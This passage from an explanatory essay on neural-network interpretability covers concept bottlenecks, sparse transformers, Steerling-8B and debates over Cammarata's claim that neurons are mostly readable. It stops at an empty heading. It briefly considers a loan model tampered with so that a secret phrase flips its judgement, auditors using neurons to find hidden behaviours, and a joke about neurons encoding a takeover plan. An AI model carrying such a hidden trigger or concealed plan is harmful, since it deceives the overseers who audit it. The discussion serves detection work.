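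The pragmatic approach is better for the bank's engineers for now, because it answers the questions they have with the resources they have. The regulator, who has to rule out a hidden phrase in every possible letter, still has a reason to want the complete account, though nobody can supply it yet.

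## Does building a model to be interpretable remove the problem?

The bank could use a model that people can read from the start, instead of training a network and then explaining it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace the model. If an explanation matches the loan model on 90 per cent of applications, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

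Rudin also denies that courts and lenders gain much accuracy in return. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, an algorithm found a three-rule model that was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. A defendant can apply those rules himself and check whether the court has counted his earlier offences correctly.

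Rudin argues more generally that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and that the more of them there are, the more likely one is to be simple. Finding a simple one can take more computation and expertise than training a black box. She therefore suggests that anyone who sells a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

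The evidence for her premise is strongest for tabular data, where every column already has a meaning. In 2018, for example, FICO and several universities ran a competition to explain a black-box model trained on loan data. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. That result may not hold for another bank's data, but the bank can train both kinds of model and compare their accuracy.

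Photographs and text are harder because the inputs are pixels and tokens, and a rule about individual pixels would be meaningless to people. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, although a network still determines what counts as similar. For language, nobody has built a model that people can read in full and that writes as well as a large network. A bank that uses only the application form can probably follow Rudin's advice, but one that also wants to use the letter will need a network in part of its system.

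### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck confines the network to the part of the job that needs it. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. For the loan model, it would work like this:

1. People label old applications with a short list of concepts, such as "high debt", "late payments" and "stable job".
2. A network learns to read an application and give each concept a score between 0 and 1.
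3. A simple formula turns the scores into a decision, and it receives nothing else.

Suppose the formula is

refusal score = 3 × high debt + 2 × late payments − 2 × stable job

and the bank refuses anyone above 2.5. An applicant with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 2.7 + 1.6 − 1.4 = 2.9, so the bank refuses her. If she then proves that she has a permanent job, a loan officer can change 0.7 to 1. Her refusal score falls to 2.3, and the bank approves her. With an ordinary network, there would be no such number to correct.

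But the scores can carry information beyond what their names describe. This is called leakage. Suppose two applicants send identical forms, but only one mentions grandchildren in their letter.

| | High debt | Late payments | Stable job | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No grandchildren** | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.25 | Approve |
| **Grandchildren** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.85 | Refuse |

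Their debts are the same, so the extra 0.2 comes from the grandchildren. The bank would tell the second applicant that her debts were the main reason, which would be consistent with the arithmetic. Checking the concept labels would not reveal the problem, because both applicants do have high debt and both scores are above 0.5.

Training can encourage this. If the bank trains the network and the formula together, training rewards any change to a score that improves the final decisions, even if the change has nothing to do with the concept. The bank can instead train the network only on the concept labels, and the formula only on the true concepts. Koh and colleagues tried both methods on photographs of 200 bird species. The version trained separately identified about 76 per cent of the birds, the version trained together about 80 per cent, and an ordinary network about 82 per cent. Leakage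 may explain some of the four-point difference between the first two. When the task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

Researchers have found several ways to test for leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even from two scores, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", for images that showed neither digit. The scores should have been useless, but the model did clearly better than chance. The bank could run a similar test by training a probe to detect grandchildren from the concept scores alone, among applicants whose true concepts are the same. It could also replace the scores with the true values and check whether decisions improve, as they should, or get worse.

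The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. Both applicants in the table then get 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the bank refuses both. Rounding usually lowers accuracy, partly because the list of concepts leaves out things that matter. Havasi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a separate channel for whatever the list misses. This is more transparent than hiding the same information in "high debt", but part of the reason for a decision is then unnamed.

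### Networks with almost no connections

A bottleneck makes only the last step readable, and the network that produces the scores is as hard to read as any other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, gradually tightening the limit until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, the network has little scope to spread a concept across many neurons.

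The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the place where the text ends.

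Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another circuit to predict a mistake, which is a better test than a high score. The circuit helps determine whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If two of the first 10 tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, and if only one is, it is 0.1. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. When they tried long lists on the complete model, it made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

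The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), gives evidence that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

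The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can be both sparser and more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They also linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and found that changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output. This is a promising way to study ordinary models, but it makes the sparse model a post hoc explanation, which has to pass the usual tests.

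### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a start-up, has applied the bottleneck idea to a language model with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement from February, presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how the concepts enter the calculation:

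1. A large network turns the text into a list of numbers, h, at each position.
2. One small component scores about 33,000 named concepts, and another scores about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model developed in training. The finished model keeps only the 32 highest named scores and the 128 highest unnamed ones.
3. Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by the scores and adds them up.
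4. The model adds a residual, which is whatever part of h the concepts failed to reproduce.
5. A final linear step turns the total into a logit for every possible token.

Because the last step is linear, each logit splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual. But the residual is defined as h, the network's original list of numbers, minus the other two parts, so the split would be just as exact if the concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, they trained the concepts to reproduce as much of h as possible, and randomly removed the residual during training so that the model couldn't depend on it.

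They report that the concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the logits, or 89.3 per cent after the model learned to follow instructions. The formula is

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This combines the named concepts with the unnamed ones, so the figure doesn't reveal how much of a prediction goes through concepts with names. All three of these invented cases score about 87 per cent:

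| Named | Unnamed | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the second case, the named concepts contribute almost nothing. In the third, the named and unnamed concepts cancel out, and the residual supplies the entire logit. A buyer should therefore ask for the named concepts' share separately, with the signs of the contributions. Someone could name the unnamed concepts after training, but those names would be post hoc labels, like the ones people give to sparse autoencoder features.

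The residual also matters more than one might expect from its share. Madsen and colleagues compared designs with and without a residual, and kept it because the designs without it lost too much capability. However, Guide Labs says that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard tests.

Even a prediction that came entirely from named concepts would be only partly explained. The concept components make up about 4 per cent of the model's weights. The rest is an ordinary network, and the split doesn't show why that network made a concept active. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary for the public, calls it "not a fully transparent model".

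Another part of the design does help with the problem that a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so its training included many texts with gaps, and a blank is a reasonable way to represent a missing word. The method is still imperfect because its scores average gradients over blends of the blank and the word, which never occurred in training.

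### Do the concepts match their names?

A claim that a model is inherently interpretable still needs testing, and for Steerling that claim depends largely on the names given to the model's concepts. Language models wrote the names, and an automatic labeller then applied them to about 11 billion passages of training text. The names fit the labelled text in a pilot study, where people saw words that were unusually common in the passages for one concept and rated how well various names fitted on a scale from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts.

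The concepts' names may not fit what the model computes. A language model rated how well each name in a sample matched the words that the concept makes Steerling more likely to produce, and the average was 3.81 out of 5 after instruction training. Guide Labs also says that Steerling detects named concepts in new text with a score of 96.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

None of these tests would catch leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. It could detect sport reliably and promote words about sport while still passing on the gender of the person in the text. Their main defence was to replace the model's own concept scores with the correct labels for part of the training, since extra information in a score is useless if the score isn't used. They phased this out before training ended, because no labels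 are available when people use the model. After that, training could again reward scores that carried extra information.

Building a concept into a model's structure also doesn't guarantee that people can use it to control the model. After the first stage of training, Madsen and colleagues tried to push the model towards chosen concepts. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however hard they pushed, which they link to some concepts being less frequent. They had to add training specifically for this kind of control, which raised the average score for how strongly the concept appeared in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

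### Accuracy and outside checks

The table compares Steerling with ordinary models of similar size, mostly using scores their developers reported. LLaDA is the closest in design, since it also learns by filling in hidden tokens.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Average before instruction training | Average after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
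| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The two averages cover different sets of tests. Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10 per cent of its peers on average. That is roughly right for the first column of scores if Gemma 1, at 60.4, is included, but in the second column Steerling is about a quarter below the average of the others. The comparison models are also old and far behind the best of 2026. The concepts may not account for the whole gap, because Steerling had less training, most of which included little mathematics or code.

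Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept components. They conclude that the components reduce performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The smallest models distort this result, since the list of concepts takes up about 89 per cent of the weights in a model with 10 million weights. For Steerling's design, the fitted curves imply that with unlimited size and data, a model with concepts would have a lower loss than one without, at 1.94 against 2.66. But the uncertainty range for the 1.94 runs from about 0.1 to 2.5, so the curves can't establish how much the components would affect a much larger model.

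Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have published a test of Steerling's explanations. Outsiders could run one because the weights are public, but Guide Labs didn't release the training code with them, so outsiders can't easily retrain the model to see whether the same concepts emerge. A forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that the training could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The exact split partly answers this, since changing a concept's contribution in the last step must change the logits, but it doesn't resolve the worry about what the concept means.

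### Clarity

In June 2026 the company launched an invitation-only research preview of Clarity, a chatbot built on the instruction-trained version of Steerling. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as the first inherently interpretable AI platform. Users can click on part of an answer to see its concepts and similar passages from the training data, and can strengthen or suppress a concept. Instruction training had increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, from 1.55 to 2.86 on the company's measure.

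Madsen and colleagues claim only that the training passages are similar to the output, and they explicitly do not claim that the passages influenced it. The February announcement goes further, referring to training data that "drove the output".

In one demonstration, Plant and Guo ask a chatbot to describe a computer scientist, and it describes a man. When they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the answer becomes gender-neutral, which they say gives more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But suppression works partly by making words associated with the concept less likely, so it can remove gendered words without changing how the model would rank a man and a woman. An employer could test this by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's, with and without the concept suppressed.

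### What a design can guarantee

A strict bottleneck lets the regulator check the model's decision in every possible case, which post hoc methods can't do. If the formula in the loan model receives only ten concepts, each rounded to yes or no, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the bank can print its decision for each one. The list covers every letter anyone could write, so the regulator can check, for example, that the bank never refuses somebody with low debt and no late payments. Steerling's structure doesn't allow such a list, because its scores and residual can take a vast range of values.

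The list doesn't show how the network gets from a letter to a combination of answers. If somebody had tampered with the network so that an odd phrase changed "high debt" from yes to no, applicants with high debt could get loans by using the phrase, and the list would look the same. The design guarantees that only the ten answers reach the formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the "high debt" answer reflects whether the applicant has high debt. The bank has to test that on the network that gives the answers, as it would for any other network.

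Building a model to be interpretable can avoid the problem for some concepts. The debt ratio is on the form, so a one-line program can compare it with 40 per cent without a network. The bank would need a network only for concepts found solely in the letter, and it may be able to do without those concepts.

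## Have claims that interpretability is solved held up?

Two prominent claims have persuaded many people that researchers understand neural networks, or soon will. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and UK authorities, incorrectly, that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in an essay that most neurons in language models are easy to understand. His claim is more cautious than the essay's title, and research from outside Goodfire supports part of it. But he never claimed that interpretability was solved, and his evidence doesn't show that it is.

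### "Resolved this issue"

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, wrote to President Biden about AI policy. In one paragraph, the firm answered people who support AI safety guidelines because models are black boxes. It said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. It later included the same paragraph in written evidence to the UK House of Lords. The wording is reproduced in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that warns about advanced AI.

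The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter to Biden. So did Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

The firm was defending open-source models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. A company can't take such a model back after releasing it, so a hidden fault is harder to fix than in one it runs itself. This is a reason to be careful about releasing a model that nobody understands, whereas researchers who can explain a model may be able to find its faults before release.

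Even if the claim had been true, it wouldn't have shown that open-source models were safe, because someone who understood every weight in a model could still use it to write a computer virus. Publishing the weights helps outsiders study a model, and many of the experiments on Llama, Gemma and Qwen depended on it, but it doesn't guarantee that those experiments will succeed.

Interpretability researchers rejected the statement at once. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI called it quite accurate to say that we don't understand how neural networks work.

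Casado, one of the people behind the claim, later acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement he signed, and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". If Anyone Builds It reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

### What researchers could explain in 2023

The firm didn't specify which advances it meant. The best results of that year covered very little.

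| Result from 2023 | Model | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoder | One layer with 512 neurons | Every model in public use |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit for names | GPT-2 small | Everything except one kind of sentence |
| OpenAI's automatic descriptions of neurons | GPT-2 XL, with 307,200 neurons | About 98% of the neurons |

People were already using GPT-4, a far more capable model than any of these. Bricken and colleagues had also rated single neurons in their small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

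Anthropic published its first detailed look inside a model in public use only in May 2024. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet but called them a fraction of the total. They had no estimate of how many features there were, and said that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model.

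That optimism didn't last either. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how, by 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers named "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

### The cat-and-car neuron

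Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-authored *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper about InceptionV1, an early image network from Google. One neuron in the network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata looks at that neuron again. He had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times, but had never spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. When he did, he concluded that they share a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

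Other images support this. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted a response to pool tables, so these cases are better evidence for the "V shape" label than how plausible it sounds.

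Without such predictions, it is too easy to find a common theme. In a study of BERT, annotators found patterns in random sets of sentences. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The example is meant to show that a jumble may have a hidden logic, but someone determined to find a theme could probably find one in most lists of six things.

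Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This weakens the simplest explanation, that the neuron just detects V shapes. If it responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally sharp V on a pool table, "V shape" alone won't predict its activations.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's broader claim is about why a neuron responds to several things. If the cause is superposition, the mixture is arbitrary, so knowing one thing the neuron responds to doesn't help anyone guess the others.

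He thinks most neurons instead develop through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that are related to the ones it already has. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the start and end would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

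Two results from InceptionV1 support him:

- *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons, which Cammarata and his co-authors read as the network storing the car there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.
- He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In the new version, which had the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret.

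He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated concepts shared neurons because of a lack of space, the smallest networks should have had the most sharing. He found instead that their neurons were just less specific. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. However, Elhage and colleagues did produce superposition in a tiny network, and the InceptionV1 finding may not apply to language models, since they may organise concepts differently from image networks.

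Recursive generalization also allows very different meanings to count as "related". Suppose a neuron in the bank's loan model first detected grandchildren, then extended to pensions, and then to low incomes. Each step is reasonable, so the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. But a regulator would care a lot whether it made the model refuse an applicant because of her income or because of her grandchildren, and couldn't tell which just from knowing that the meanings are related.

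### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron calculates two totals from its inputs. It passes one of them, the gate, through a function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, then multiplies the result by the other total. If the function returns 3 and the other total is −2, the activation is −6. The neuron then adds −6 times a fixed list of numbers to the model's running total, so a negative activation has the opposite effect from a positive one.

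Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that is strongly positive for late payments and strongly negative for Korean text has two unrelated jobs, but each of its poles has only one. Even if we count such a neuron as a success, a 90 per cent success rate for poles gives a lower rate for neurons, which would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent if a neuron's two poles were independent. There is a reason to count the poles separately, since they do different things, but the figure does not mean that 90 per cent of neurons have one meaning.

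The figure also depends on how many weak activations the investigators include. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages and technologies of the same period, such as steam engines. The neuron responds to one subject if only strong activations count, but to several related subjects if all of them do. In the small samples he examined more closely, he found that about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

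He calls the essay a "working hypothesis". He says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he doesn't want anyone to rely on it too heavily. He thinks knowing why things share a neuron matters more than deciding whether they count as one thing.

### From 1.7 to 70 per cent

Cammarata also reported a result for GPT-2 XL, which he and his colleagues studied at OpenAI in 2023. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023, the figure for the model was 1.7 per cent.

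The earlier figure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. They scored each neuron in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some other passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token.
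3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The 1.7 per cent are the about 5,200 neurons that scored above 0.7 when the passages included some that strongly activated the neuron. Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variance in the activations (0.7² = 0.49).

So the 2023 project tested whether a description could predict activations, while the 2026 figure is a judgement about whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can pass either test and fail the other, as in these invented cases:

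| Neuron | Predictable from a description (2023) | One main meaning (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to late payments, but with a strength that no short description predicts | No | Yes |
| Responds to late payments and Korean text, both very predictably | Yes | No |

It would therefore be wrong to say that researchers understand 41 times as many neurons as they did in 2023. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the essay is an important contribution, makes the same point about the more common comparison between 1.7 and 90 per cent. That comparison also involves different models and counts poles instead of neurons.

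The GPT-2 XL result is at least for the same model that was tested in 2023, which suggests that the low score then was partly due to the tools. Repeating the 2023 test with a current model writing the descriptions and making the predictions would show how much of the improvement comes from better tools and how much from a different definition.

The sample of 500 is large enough for a rough estimate. If the investigators chose the neurons at random, the standard error is

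√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.020

The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 66 to 74 per cent. With 5,000 neurons, it would shrink to about 69 to 71 per cent.

This interval covers only the chance variation from sampling neurons. It doesn't cover mistakes by the people or AI tools that judged the neurons, which would affect a larger sample just as much. Suppose 55 per cent of neurons really have one main meaning, and the judge recognises all of them but also wrongly accepts a third of the rest. The measured figure would be 0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 3 = 70 per cent, and the true figure would be far outside the interval. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of threshold for weak activations, or apply to any model other than GPT-2 XL.

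### The companion paper

Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one behind the 90 per cent figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons.

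They first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the original loss was 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, since the weak ones matter little on average.

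They then traced which parts of the network activate each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the others. This is a better test than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look similar, because it also examines the neuron's effects.

Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested them in three ways:

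| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The last two results are impressive because a vague description would probably fail those tests. The 95 per cent figure is easier to misread. Most random text has nothing to do with banking, so the description "banking" might score nearly as well as "late payments" for a neuron that responds only to late payments.

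Neurons that are rarely active raise another difficulty. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of the passages that activate it and 95 per cent of those that don't. The judge will flag 95 passages correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages will activate the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and say that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, not that every neuron means one thing. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A mode like that would barely affect an average score, but a regulator looking for a hidden phrase would need to know about it.

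### Tests from outside Goodfire

Other researchers had already found neurons easier to use than commonly thought. Arora and colleagues had built small circuits from them in Llama 3.1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a model's most active neurons are about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder, a substitute network trained to imitate the model's neurons. Many of the transcoder's features were copies of single neurons. But the transcoder also represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so someone who studied only neurons would miss them.

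*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the best independent support for Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output shows the connection, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

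In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. This fits Cammarata's suggestion that researchers should think less about what a neuron responds to and more about what it does. The result doesn't confirm his 90 per cent figure, because the two numbers measure different things.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The bank could therefore use neurons to look for problems without training a separate tool first.

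An outside team has also tested the companion paper's result about weak activations, using 23 open models. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each model had to keep on an average token to stay within the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

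| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Cammarata argues that size helps because the neurons of larger models are more specific and easier to recognise. That may be true of each neuron, but explaining what the larger model did with one token means considering about 20 times as many neurons.

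Even a small unexplained share is still a lot of neurons. If Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent also applied to the 286,000 neurons needed for a token in the largest Gemma 3 model, about 5,700 to 11,400 of them would remain unexplained, and explaining a whole letter involves hundreds of tokens.

inneratom-ai also found that the companion paper's figure depends on what counts. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, the "shared expert" that processes every token. With that group included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. If researchers rank all the neurons together, it needs 12 per cent, which is still a small share but more than 7.8.

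None of this tests whether neurons have one main job. As of 28 November, inneratom-ai was planning a separate study of the 90 per cent.

### What the critics dispute

Nanda found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

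Cammarata argues in the essay that neurons often look polysemantic because the observer hasn't found the right explanation yet. He describes a neuron that was mostly active on "pr" but also on strings of apparently random characters from web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words when he decoded them. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated functions had a similar explanation. It was detecting that the word "boat" would come next, and the tool had missed this because it analyzed only earlier text.

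These are convincing examples of bad tools making a neuron look worse than it is. But the argument is too strong as a general reply to Nanda, because if every apparent mixture is a sign that the investigator should keep looking, no neuron could count against the theory. Cammarata would have to specify in advance what an arbitrary mixture would look like, and how long people should search for a common theme before accepting that there isn't one.

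Nanda's more important objection is that labelling individual neurons, however many, doesn't explain the behaviour they produce in combination. In his deliberately silly example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects is harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal the plan.

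Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about, because, as in a crossword, each answer makes the others easier. "Deception", for instance, may consist of many smaller mechanisms that researchers would recognise only after mapping the surrounding ones.

The companion paper's work on how neurons connect is a step in that direction. But Cammarata himself calls it "highly speculative" that studying neurons and their connections might be most of what we need. Most neurons could be readable even if that idea is wrong.

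Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

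Potts's description fits the essay's more speculative parts better than its claims about neurons, especially now that the companion paper is out. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, though they may seem to conflict, because a label such as "late payments" can be correct and still leave out almost everything about how the neuron works with hundreds of thousands of others.

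Another criticism is that a description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the names for BERT's neurons failed on a different collection of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters' response to both of Goodfire's publications, notes that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations a model hadn't met before. It also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

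Goodfire's business is interpretability, and investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. That doesn't make its research wrong, and other people can check the results because they are on open models. But the essay hasn't been peer reviewed, and its figures for Qwen3-32B still come only from Goodfire.

### What enthusiasts added

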